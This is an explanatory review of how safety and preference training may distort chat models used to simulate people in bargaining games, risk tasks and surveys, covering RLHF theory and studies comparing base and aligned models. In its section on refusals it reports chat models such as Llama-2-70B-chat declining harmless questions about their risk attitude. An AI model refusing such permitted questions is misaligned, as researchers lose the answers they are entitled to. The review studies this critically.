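# How safety fine-tuning and refusal training may distort language models used to simulate people

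## How chat models are made and used as simulated participants

A simulated participant is a language model that answers a survey or plays an experimental game in place of a person. Economists, psychologists and political scientists use simulated participants to pilot studies, to try variations that would cost too much with real people, and sometimes to forecast what people will do. They nearly always use chat models, which are language models that developers have trained further to be helpful and to decline dangerous requests. This further training may also change how a model bargains, takes risks and answers questions, which matters when researchers treat its choices as evidence about people.

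In the ultimatum game, for example, one player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another, the responder. Both keep their shares if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), Fan, Murugan and colleagues had 40 copies of a chat model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, play the responder at offers from 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. The copies began to accept once the offer passed about 30. In the human experiments that *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024) reviews, proposers mostly offer 40% to 50% of the money, and responders reject an offer of 10% about nine times in ten.

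Whether the model is a good stand-in for people depends on how closely the share of model runs that accept each offer matches the share of people who accept it. A threshold of 30 can't settle this, because people have different thresholds. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) uses the word "distortion" for consistent differences between simulated and human behaviour, and a systematic gap between these two distributions is one. The gap can be in the average or in the spread. Forty simulated responders who all switch at 30 might match the human average exactly and still misrepresent a population in which some people accept 10 and others refuse 40.

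A gap also doesn't show what caused it, since the model may have had it before being trained to be helpful or safe. To attribute the gap to that training, a researcher needs a base-aligned pair, meaning the same developer's model before and after the training.

### From text predictor to chat model

Every chat model starts as a base model, which its developers train only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of writing. The model scores well when it gives high probability to the token that came next, whether or not the text is kind, sensible or true. If seven in ten passages about a stingy offer continue with a refusal, the best-scoring model gives refusal a probability of 70%. A base model could therefore serve as a model of people as they appear in writing, though they may differ from people with real money at stake.

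Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and an aligned model is a base model that has been through it. The first step is usually instruction tuning. A base model may well continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in text, so developers train it on requests paired with good answers. Instruction tuning uses the same scoring rule as pretraining and changes only the text, which now shows how a helpful assistant replies.

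Preference training changes the training objective. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard recipe. The tuned model writes two answers to one prompt, such as "coffee" and "tea" for a request to suggest a drink (the paper's example), and a human rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a number $r$. The predicted probability that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers with a high $r$. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model.

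Preference training rewards responses that raters approve of. A rater may prefer that an assistant respond graciously to an insulting offer, but angrily reject the same offer herself. Raters also don't always agree on which response is better. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two projects in which raters agreed with one another on 68% and 72% of comparisons.

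Refusal training uses examples in which the right response to an unsafe request is to decline, and developers can mix these into either of the stages above. In principle, the change could be very narrow. Korbak and colleagues describe an idealized case in which a dialogue system must never curse. One sets the probability of every text containing a curse to zero and rescales the rest, which preserves their relative probabilities. Refusal training this narrow would not change how a model plays the ultimatum game, since neither answer in the game is unsafe.

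One result from Fan and colleagues is a small hint that real training is messier. They also gave their model a choice between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of a larger prize. They examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features with readable labels. One of the ten most active features was labeled "The assistant is explaining why it cannot fulfill an unethical request", although nothing about the lottery is unethical. But another language model wrote the labels, an active feature need not influence the choice, and Fan and colleagues did not reduce this feature's activity to see whether the model's choices changed. They acknowledge that the tool may simply pick out features with little bearing on the task.

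### Silicon samples and *homo silicus*

The idea of using language models in place of people is slightly older than ChatGPT. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was at first a plain text predictor with no preference training. Political scientists gave it the backstories of real respondents to American election surveys to create one simulated subject per respondent, and found that the simulated answers followed the human ones closely. They called these simulated groups silicon samples.

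Economists call a language model used as a simulated participant *homo silicus*, a term from Horton, Filippas and Manning's *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023). The name is modelled on *homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. An economist gives *homo economicus* a budget and preferences and deduces what it will do. With *homo silicus*, the economist writes these into a prompt and runs the model. Horton and colleagues give two reasons to expect the models to behave like people. The training text contains a great deal of social information, including most of published social science, and developers design the models to respond to prompts much as a human would.

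The second reason looks weak for a chat model. The works that Horton and colleagues cite for it describe RLHF, which trains a model to give the reply that raters want from an assistant rather than the reply a typical person would give. One of their own results shows what can go wrong. They asked GPT-4 whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, using six political personas and four price rises, and collected 100 answers for each combination. As one would expect, socialist personas disapproved more than libertarian ones, and steeper rises drew more disapproval. But in about half of the combinations all 100 answers were identical, which would be unlikely among 100 real people who shared a political label.

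Aher and colleagues had more success with the ultimatum game. Their prompts described a scene in which, for example, Mr. Wagner offers Ms. Huang \$4 out of \$10, and ended just before Ms. Huang's decision. They used 10,000 pairs of names to stand for different people. The largest of the five GPT models they tried on this game came close to the human pattern, almost always accepting half or more and rarely accepting a tenth or less, while smaller models accepted at much the same rate whatever the offer. But when asked to simulate people guessing obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium, newer models gave most simulated people the exactly correct answer. Aher and colleagues suspected alignment training, whose aims include truthfulness, but they had no base and aligned versions of the same model to compare.

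### Three tasks, and three ways to read off an answer

Research on simulated participants mixes three tasks that are easy to confuse: playing a game for oneself, predicting one person, and predicting a population. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats them separately.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gives a clear example of a model playing a game. Its baseline prompt tells the model that it is a helpful assistant, assigns it the role of responder in a division of \$100, and asks for the smallest amount it would accept. To predict one person's choice, the model would instead need information about her. For example, it could be told that she refused \$20 and \$30 in earlier rounds and asked how likely she is to refuse \$40. To predict a population's choices, it would have to give the share of a group that accepts \$20.

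A model can be good at playing a game and bad at predicting how people play it, or the reverse. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the example of a model that always plays the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only her own. Its moves would be a poor forecast of human moves, because people depart from equilibrium in systematic ways, but the same model could still predict those departures when asked to. Persona prompts make the two tasks harder to separate, since a model that plays "as a fair-minded person" is partly playing and partly predicting.

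Models that predict individuals well do not always match populations well. Among the 20 models that Huang and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third at predicting individuals and ninth at matching populations, while Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, ranked eighteenth and second. The reason seems to be how much the models' answers vary. The general-purpose models near the top of either ranking reproduced between 0.53 and 0.70 of the human standard deviation, compared with 0.93 for Centaur. Guessing the typical answer is a sound way to predict one stranger's choice, but it produces a simulated population with far too few unusual people. These general-purpose models are all aligned, and the comparison included none of their base versions, so it does not show how much of the missing variation comes from post-training.

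Researchers also have to decide how to get a prediction from a model, and the method can matter as much as the choice of model. They can stop the text where the answer should come and compare the model's token probabilities for "accept" and "reject". They can sample answers by running the prompt many times and counting how often each answer appears. Or they can ask the model to state percentages, such as "accept 35%, reject 65%".

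For a one-word answer, the share of runs that give each answer will match the token probabilities if there are many separate runs and the sampling temperature is 1. Lower temperatures sharpen the probabilities before each draw, and higher ones flatten them. Fan and colleagues used 0.5 for their games, which would turn a 60–40 split into roughly 69–31. Their 40 copies received the same prompt, so they were 40 draws from one distribution, without the differences in character found among 40 people.

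Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the methods on survey questions and on a toy problem in which the prompt gave a coin's bias and asked for a flip. The model's token probabilities for heads and tails were far from that bias. The model came much closer when it stated the percentages or wrote out 30 flips in a single reply.

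The survey results followed the same order. Meister and colleagues scored each method by total variation distance, which is 0 when the predicted distribution equals the human one and 1 when the two do not overlap. GPT-4 scored 0.229 with stated percentages, 0.278 with 30 answers in one reply, and 0.550 with token probabilities. Treating every option as equally likely would have scored 0.363, so GPT-4 predicted public opinion fairly well with the first two methods but worse than a uniform guess with the third. Much of the third method's error came from overconfidence. When Meister and colleagues flattened GPT-4's token probabilities with a higher temperature, the distance fell to 0.273.

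This complicates the choice of method when comparing base and aligned models. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) uses token probabilities from base models and stated percentages from aligned ones. This gives each kind of model its best method but mixes the effect of training with the effect of elicitation. Shapira and colleagues use token probabilities from both, which separates the two effects better but can miss knowledge about people that an aligned model would reveal if asked for percentages. Both approaches are valid, but they measure somewhat different things.

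### Why preference training should change the choices

There is a theoretical reason to expect distortion, and it comes from the objective that RLHF maximizes. Developers do not chase reward alone, because a model that did so would drift into whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It has an exact solution:

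$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The starting model has usually been instruction-tuned already, but a base model is enough for the illustration. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A smaller $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight.

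In an invented example, a base model accepts a certain low offer 55% of the time, acceptance earns 1 more unit of reward than refusal, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of acceptance start at 55 to 45, or about 1.22. Training multiplies them by $e^{1/0.5} = e^{2}$, about 7.39, which gives odds of about 9.03 and an acceptance rate of about 90%. Under the rater formula above, a one-unit difference in reward means that 73% of raters preferred acceptance. The trained model is therefore more one-sided than both the base model and the raters. The acceptance rate would be 77% if $\beta$ were 1 and over 99.99% if $\beta$ were 0.1.

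This can happen without any training on ultimatum games. The reward model scores any answer it is given, so if raters liked agreeable replies elsewhere, an agreeable reply here may well receive the extra unit of reward. The direction of the change depends on what raters rewarded. If they had rewarded standing up to unfairness, the same formula would have cut acceptance from 55% to about 14%. The spread of choices can also widen. A base model that accepts 90% of the time would end up at 55% if refusal earned an extra unit of reward. The formula predicts that choices will move wherever the reward model scores the options differently, and that a lean shared by the base model and the raters will grow.

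A second argument is that pretraining and preference training fit distributions differently. Pretraining is mass-covering. It severely penalizes the model for giving almost no probability to something that people do write, so the model must keep some probability on everything. Preference training is mode-seeking. It penalizes the model for producing answers that score badly, but hardly at all for never producing an acceptable answer. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the difference using a target distribution with several peaks, or modes. A mass-covering fit spreads over all of them, while a mode-seeking fit may settle on one. If half of a population accepts anything and the other half insists on at least 40, a mode-seeking fit could reproduce only one of the two groups.

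The two kinds of training minimize the KL divergence in opposite directions. Developers have a practical reason to stay with the mode-seeking direction, because the other would require samples from the ideal distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that drawing such samples is intractable. The same paper finds that the usual methods of reasoning training, which reward answers that a program can check, use the mode-seeking direction.

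This second argument is easy to overrate. Mode-seeking and mass-covering training give the same result when the model is flexible enough to match its target exactly, and a choice between "accept" and "reject" is easy to match. In that case, the reward formula alone determines the result. Mode-seeking should matter more for long answers, which have many possible wordings, of which training explores only a few. Hu and colleagues call the objective of instruction tuning mode-seeking, but instruction tuning in the narrow sense, which trains on example answers, uses the same mass-covering objective as pretraining on a much narrower set of texts.

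In the extreme case, the model stops giving minority answers, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. Suppose that 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A model that maximizes reward with no penalty gives the first answer every time, because its reward is slightly higher. Korbak and colleagues stress that a flawless reward model would not help, since the problem is the objective of maximizing reward. The penalty prevents total collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under this kind of objective, every option with a nonzero probability in the starting model keeps a nonzero probability.

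But the penalty has a drawback, which is the main concern of Xiao and colleagues: it ties the trained model to the starting model's preferences. If the starting model favours one of two answers by 99 to 1 and raters are evenly split, the trained model stays at 99 to 1. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, the starting models' preferences within a pair were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' were much more even. They think length may explain this, since every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. If so, the problem is worse for free text than for a one-word choice.

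Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, chosen so that the trained model reproduces the split among raters. This may improve an assistant, but it seems to match a simulated participant to the wrong people. They treat the starting model as the source of bias and the raters as the truth. A researcher who wants to know how people respond to low offers has more use for the starting model's record of what people write, and little use for the raters' views on how an assistant should reply.

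Social scientists have long distinguished normative accounts of how people should choose from descriptive accounts of how they do choose. Shapira and colleagues propose that alignment pushes models from the descriptive towards the normative, so that the models predict what people endorse rather than what they do. The researchers test this idea on 120 pairs of base and aligned models.

The ultimatum game shows both the appeal of the proposal and a complication. In practice, most responders refuse an offer of 10% of the money. Under one normative account, that of textbook economics, a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. Under another, closer to everyday morality, the proposer should offer a fair split, but it is less clear whether a good person punishes one who doesn't. Shapira and colleagues use "normative" for both the rational answer and the socially approved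 one. The two agree in many situations, but where they conflict, as they do over a low offer, the proposal alone is not enough to predict which answer an aligned model will give. It does imply that the model's error should be small where people behave as the norm recommends and large where they retaliate, bluff or hold a grudge.

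## Risk-taking after training on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty

Economic theory does not prescribe how much risk a person should take, so neither accepting nor declining a fair bet is a mistake. The idea that alignment makes models more normative therefore does little to predict how it will affect their choices between gambles. If those choices change, the model's risk preferences have changed, and anyone using it as a simulated participant needs to know whether the new preferences match people's.

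Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave a chat model extra training on harmless, helpful or honest answers and measured its risk-taking before and after. They conclude that this training makes models more risk-averse. The paper first circulated in 2024 as *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, and the tasks, the starting model and many of the numbers have changed since then.

### A gamble with no expected gain

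The 2024 version used three main tasks. In the first, the model had to choose 180 times whether to call itself risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, with the options in varying order. In the second, it received \$10 and could stake any part of it on an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. In the third, it had to split money between a fund of American shares and a ten-year Treasury note, given the past returns and volatility of each.

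The gamble has a simple property that matters for everything that follows. If the model stakes $x$ dollars, it gains $x$ half the time and loses $x$ half the time:

$$E[\text{gain}] = 0.5\,x - 0.5\,x = 0$$

The expected final sum is \$10 whatever the stake. A larger stake $x$ only moves the two outcomes, $10 + x$ and $10 - x$, further apart. A risk-neutral player is indifferent between all stakes, and a risk-averse one should stake nothing. A model that cuts its stake from \$7 to \$2 therefore loses no expected money, so the cut is not by itself an error.

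The 2025 version changed the odds to a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. On the usual reading, a winner also keeps the stake, so each dollar staked earns $0.33 \times 2.5 - 0.67 = 0.155$ dollars on average. Staking nothing instead of everything gives up an expected \$1.55, but a small stake can still be reasonable. A player with logarithmic utility (a textbook form of risk aversion) and no other money would stake about 62 cents. The wording is also ambiguous. If "two and a half times" is the whole payout, each dollar staked loses 17.5 cents on average, and only a risk-seeking player should stake anything.

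In the newer version, each model also rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and chooses one of six options, ranging from a guaranteed 28 to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Each model answers each question 100 times.

### The treatment

The training examples come from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. There are 58 on harmlessness, 59 on helpfulness and 61 on honesty, and each pairs a request with a better and a worse reply. The harmlessness examples look much like refusal training. For example, when a user asks how to make a bomb, the better reply declines. In a typical helpfulness example, the better reply gives the command that downloads a file, and in a typical honesty example, it correctly explains why the sky is blue. Human judges classed 48 of the 58 harmlessness examples as related to risk, and none of the helpfulness or honesty examples.

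Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned four variants of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, one on each set and one on all three together. They call the starting model unaligned, but it had already been fine-tuned. In the 2024 version of their paper, it was OpenPipe's *mistral-ft-optimized-1227*, which its model card describes as a merge of four Mistral 7B models fine-tuned by other developers. The 2025 version instead names the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, but reports the same test accuracies for the starting model and the same earnings-call scores, to the last decimal. Two different models are unlikely to produce identical figures, so some of the 2025 results probably still come from the OpenPipe model.

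In either case, the experiment measures how a small amount of extra training changes a model that already behaves like an assistant, not how an aligned model differs from its base model.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on alignment questions to check that the training had worked. The starting model got 56% right on harmlessness, 50% on helpfulness and 47% on honesty, and the combined variant got between 95% and 100% on each. But each question offers two replies, so guessing would score about 50%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already given safety training, scored only 52% on harmlessness before the extra training, even though it would probably have refused to help someone build a bomb. The scores may partly measure whether a model can handle the test format, in which case some of the apparent gain in ethics comes from practice at answering that kind of question.

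### What changed, and after which training

In the 2024 version, 175 of the combined variant's 179 answers (98%) described the model as risk-averse, whereas 81% of the starting model's answers had described it as risk-loving. The average stake in the even gamble fell from \$6.98 to \$1.82, and the share of money in the stock fund fell from 50% to 35%. When the prompt gave returns from recessions only, that share fell from 43% to 4%. But shares may well have done worse than Treasury notes in those periods, which would make 4% a sensible answer for almost anyone.

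With harmlessness training alone, the model called itself risk-neutral all 180 times and staked exactly \$5 in every run. Its average stake fell by about \$2, and the standard deviation fell from \$3.40 to zero. In a simulated population, this loss of variation may be a more serious distortion than the lower average.

The 2025 results are less tidy:

| Measure | Starting model | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
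|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Risk-averse" answers out of 100 | 35 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Willingness to take risks (0–10) | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Stake in the new gamble (\$0–10) | 5.65 | 3.62 | 4.71 | 3.77 | 1.05 |
| Choice among six options (1 safest, 6 riskiest) | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Investment in shares (0–10) | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

The combined variant was the most cautious or joint most cautious on every measure, but the three single treatments did not consistently increase caution. Helpfulness training raised both the model's stated willingness to take risks and its investment in shares. That variant still called itself risk-averse all 100 times, so its description of itself is a poor guide to how it invested. Harmlessness training, the closest thing here to safety fine-tuning, left the self-rating unchanged and shifted the choice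 among six options less than the other two treatments did. If caution came specifically from learning to refuse dangerous requests, one would expect harmlessness training to have the larger effect on both measures.

On the question about attitudes, it is unclear how the model answered before fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning experiment, the starting model gives 54 risk-loving answers and no neutral ones. In the same paper's survey of 50 models, a model with the same name and identical averages on the other four measures gives 54% neutral answers and 4% risk-loving ones. Both sets of figures show a shift towards risk aversion, but the shift may have started from neutrality rather than from a preference for risk.

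The combined variant also saw about three times as many examples as the others, so its greater caution might come from combining three virtues or from more training on a tiny dataset. Mistral showed signs of general damage after the combined training. Its score on a sentiment-recognition test fell from 70% to 17%, and its score on riddles fell from 33% to 10%. Ouyang and colleagues note the drop in the sentiment score and suggest that the model may have become more pessimistic as well as more risk-averse. They report no control model trained on the same amount of neutral text.

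They repeated the combined training on four other chat models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Across the five models, larger gains on the alignment questions were associated with larger falls in risk-taking. Their headline estimate, that a 10% increase in "ethicality" cuts risk appetite by 2% to 8%, is based on this pattern. Each regression has more than 2,000 observations, but these are repeated answers from five models, so there are only five different gains in ethicality to explain the changes in risk. Mistral had the largest gain and one of the largest falls in risk-taking, and it has a lot of influence on a line fitted to five points.

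### Telling the model to love risk

Ouyang and colleagues tried to undo the caution with a persona prompt, telling each model that it was a risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse agent. In the 2025 gamble, the starting model adjusted its bets to fit the persona, with average stakes of \$8.76, \$7.16 and \$1.78 respectively. The combined variant staked nothing under all three instructions.

Telling the combined variant to love risk made it stake less than the \$1.05 it had staked with no instruction. The same thing happened in 2024, when the instruction lowered the stake from \$1.82 to \$0.99. In the task with six options, the combined variant chose option B every time, whatever attitude the prompt assigned. Ouyang and colleagues present the results as stubborn caution, but a model that had settled into giving one letter or one number would produce the same data. The prompt did have some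 effect, since the variant rated its own willingness to take risks at 6.22 as a risk-lover and 4.08 as a risk-averse agent.

The harmlessness variant, by contrast, did respond to persona prompts. It staked \$9.00 when told to love risk, slightly more than the starting model did, and 10 cents when told to avoid risk. This suggests that a persona prompt can still steer a model after a little harmlessness training, and may even steer it too far.

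### Refusals and caution across chat models

The fine-tuning experiment grew out of a 2024 survey of 30 finished chat models. In the even gamble, average stakes ranged from \$0.71 for Llama-2-70B-chat to the full \$10 for baichuan-vicuna-7b. Models that more often refused to name their attitude to risk tended to stake less. A model with 100 more refusals out of 180 staked about \$1.21 less, after controlling for whether it mostly called itself risk-loving.

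Safety training could cause both refusals and low stakes, but the way Ouyang and colleagues handled refusals makes the link hard to judge. They replaced each refusal with the mean of the stakes the model did name. This leaves the model's average unchanged, but it hides how few answers the average is based on and shrinks the spread. If a model refused 80 times out of 100, the reported standard deviation would be only about 45% of the standard deviation of the 20 stakes it named.

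The answers of Llama-2-70B-chat, the most cautious model in the survey, are hard to describe as a stable attitude to risk. It refused the question about attitudes 165 times out of 180. Its average stake was 7% of \$10, all of \$20, half of \$100 and about 1% of \$500. With \$30, it staked an average of \$14.87 with no variation across 100 runs, which looks more like filled-in values than choices. Refusals may have produced some of the "cautious" data.

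The 2025 survey covers 50 models, and Ouyang and colleagues write that refusals to name a stake were rare. Stakes in the new gamble ranged from nothing, for two of Google's small Gemma 2 models, to \$9.56 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude is safety-trained, so safety training does not always lead to timid betting. Across the survey, models ranked safer on a leaderboard by the company Enkrypt AI tend to be more risk-averse, but the relationship is weak. On the two measures that Ouyang and colleagues highlight, the safety ranking accounts for only 8% or 9% of the variation in the risk-aversion ranking.

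They also describe each model as having a stable "risk persona". The models' rankings stay fairly stable when the stakes are 10 or 100 times larger, but are much less consistent between tasks. Zephyr-7B-beta called itself risk-averse in 99% of its answers, then gave the highest rating of any model for willingness to take risks, 8.11 out of 10. A researcher who wants a cautious simulated investor can't rely on one of these measures to predict the others.

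### Forecasts from earnings calls

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the training had effects outside stylised gambles. They gave the Mistral variants 9,348 transcripts of large American firms' earnings calls from 2015 to 2019, in which managers discuss results with investors. For each chunk of text, the model classified how the firm planned to change its capital spending. Answers scored from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase, with "no change" and "no information" both scoring 0.

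The average score was 0.124 for the starting model, 0.050 after harmlessness training, 0.043 after helpfulness training, 0.009 after honesty training and 0.001 after all three. Ouyang and colleagues interpret the fall as excessive caution and warn that firms using such models could invest too little.

But the question is about what the managers plan, so answering it mainly requires reading comprehension. A model with no willingness to take risks could still report that a firm plans to build a factory. The scoring also can't distinguish a cautious forecast from a missing one. At least half of the combined variant's transcript scores were exactly zero, as would happen if it had mostly learnt to answer that the text gave no information. Honesty training could plausibly teach that, and it lowered the score much more than harmlessness training did.

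An additional test in the 2025 version supports the same conclusion. On a sample of 500 transcripts, combined training brought the scores of all five chat models close to zero, including GPT-4o's. Yet GPT-4o's accuracy on the alignment questions had not improved (it fell slightly on helpfulness and honesty), and its appetite for risk had barely changed. Its flatter forecasts therefore did not come from a measured rise in ethics or risk aversion.

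Although lower, the scores from the three single-treatment variants predicted firms' actual spending two quarters later better than the starting model's did. The raw regression coefficients exaggerate the improvement because the variants' scores are less spread out. Measured per standard deviation of score, the difference in later spending associated with the harmlessness variant's score was still nearly three times that associated with the starting model's. But the scores added little to what firm characteristics and past spending already predicted, since the regressions explain 87.3% of the variation whichever model's score they include. Only the combined variant's scores lost all predictive value.

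### Compared with whom?

Ouyang and colleagues take several of their tasks from experiments with people, but they don't set the models' choices beside human ones. This is deliberate. They want to characterise the models' own preferences, and they stress that no attitude to risk is right or wrong. For simulation, however, it leaves the main question open. A fall in the average stake from \$5.65 to \$1.05 is a distortion if people stake about \$5 and an improvement if they stake about \$1. (Asking a model to predict people's choices between lotteries is a different task again.)

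Some models may start out too willing to take risks. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found that the Llama and OLMo models they tested were strongly risk-seeking compared with established models of human preferences, especially in complex decisions. For those two models, becoming somewhat more cautious might bring their average closer to people's. Liu and colleagues propose a more targeted remedy: training on pairs that match a described person with that person's attitude to risk.

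*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) directly compares 100 people with six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The three tasks were steering a drone in wind, assigning urgency to patients and allocating an investment portfolio. In each task, the participant first reported how risky the situation seemed and then chose an action on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive.

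The two-step design separates a participant who sees more danger from one who dislikes danger more. Safety training could plausibly do either. Sun and colleagues fit a curve $E_i(x)$ for each participant $i$, which gives the expected action when the perceived risk is $x$, and define the risk attitude as the area under it:

$$A_i = \int_0^1 E_i(x)\,dx$$

A value near 1 means caution at every level of perceived risk, and a value near 5 means boldness. Five of the six models kept the same order relative to one another in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. That need not make it less like a person, since people combine fairly lasting risk preferences with adjustments to context (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*).

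The models' attitudes also covered a narrower range than people's. This can't be attributed to post-training, because Sun and colleagues did not test base versions, and six models would probably span a narrower range than 100 people even if they were just as varied. The narrow range is still a practical problem for simulation, and repeated runs do little to solve it, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same action 99.7% of the time when it reported a similar level of risk.

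## Predicting human choices in bargaining and repeated games

In March 2026, Shapira and colleagues tested how well 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its aligned counterpart, predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, trading and cooperation games. None of the studies of risk-taking had compared such a pair with human choices. Base models predicted better in 213 of 235 usable comparisons, but aligned models predicted better on first-round decisions, games played only once and choices between lotteries.

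Shapira and colleagues attribute this pattern to a "normative bias", a shift from descriptive to normative predictions. Their aligned models had undergone every kind of post-training, so the study can't show how much of any bias comes from safety fine-tuning.

### The games and their incentives

Three of the games come from *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a framework for two-player economic games in which players can often exchange messages.

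In the bargaining game, Alice and Bob take turns proposing how to split a sum of money. Whoever receives a proposal either accepts it, which ends the game, or rejects it and makes the next one. Waiting can be costly, because the money may lose up to 20% of its value each round, at a rate that can differ between the players. If they never agree, both get nothing. For perfectly rational players with no deadline, economic theory predicts that Alice will propose to keep the share

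$$p^* = \frac{1-\delta_B}{1-\delta_A\,\delta_B}$$

and that Bob will accept at once. Here $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the fractions of its value that money keeps from one round to the next for Alice and for Bob. If these are 0.95 and 0.8, $p^*$ is about 0.83, so Bob should settle for 17%. Judging by the ultimatum game, many people in Bob's place would refuse.

The persuasion game lasts 20 rounds. In each round, a seller learns whether a product is good or worthless and sends the buyer a message, and the buyer decides whether to pay a fixed price. In one version the price is \$100, one product in three is good, and a good one is worth \$120 to the buyer. The seller profits from every sale, so if there were only one round, the buyer would have no reason to believe any message. Over 20 rounds, the seller has a reputation to protect, because a buyer who feels cheated can stop buying. The models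 had to predict the choices of human participants, all of whom were buyers.

In the negotiation game, a seller and a buyer take turns naming a price for a product that they may value differently. Either can instead trade with an outsider called John at their own valuation, which gains them nothing. A seller who values the product at \$8,000 can always get \$8,000 from John, so she loses nothing by rejecting a lower offer.

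The remaining two games, each played for ten rounds, come from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Each player then gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players gain only if they pick the same option, but each prefers a different one. They can solve this easily and fairly by taking turns.

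### People playing against chat models

Shapira, Madmon and colleagues recruited 3,405 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing platform and had them all play against Gemini-1.5-Flash, which appeared on screen under an ordinary first name. The large sums in the games were mostly hypothetical, and someone dividing \$10,000 could read in the instructions that the average bonus was 15 cents. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks.

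In the two repeated games, 195 people played against strategies that researchers had derived in advance from GPT-4. The players knew that their opponent might be a person or an artificial agent.

Shapira and colleagues argue that this uncertainty limits the problem, because participants could not adapt their behaviour to an opponent they knew was a machine. But participants still reacted to their opponent's moves, and a chat model may not play as a person would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 always defected after the other player had defected once. In the Battle of the Sexes, it failed to alternate between the two players' preferred options. The human data may therefore contain more mutual defection and deadlock than people would produce among themselves. Predicting these data well shows that a model can anticipate how people respond to one kind of opponent.

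### From token probabilities to wins

For each human decision, Shapira and colleagues wrote a prompt with the rules, the participant's role and the history of the game so far. It ended in an unfinished line of structured text, at the point where the decision belonged. They then read off the probability that the model gave to each permitted word and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.36 and "reject" 0.54, which leaves 0.10 for all other words. The predicted chance of acceptance is

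$$\frac{0.36}{0.36+0.54} = 0.40$$

The next step was to compare these predictions with what people did. Each human decision $y_i$ counts as 1 for accepting, buying or cooperating and 0 otherwise, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the decisions and the predictions $p_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

A score of 0 means the predictions have no linear relationship with the decisions, and a negative score means the model tended to predict acceptance where people refused. The model with the higher score in each pair wins the comparison.

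Even a perfect forecaster would score well below 1, because single yes-or-no decisions are partly unpredictable. If people's true chances of accepting were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that predicted each chance exactly would score about 0.58.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted rates are right on average. Suppose people accept three equally common kinds of offer 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and a model predicts 60%, 70% and 80%. Its predictions correlate perfectly with the human rates, but a population simulated from them would accept 70% of offers instead of 50%. A winning model in this study ranks situations better than its partner, but it may not produce a realistic simulated population.

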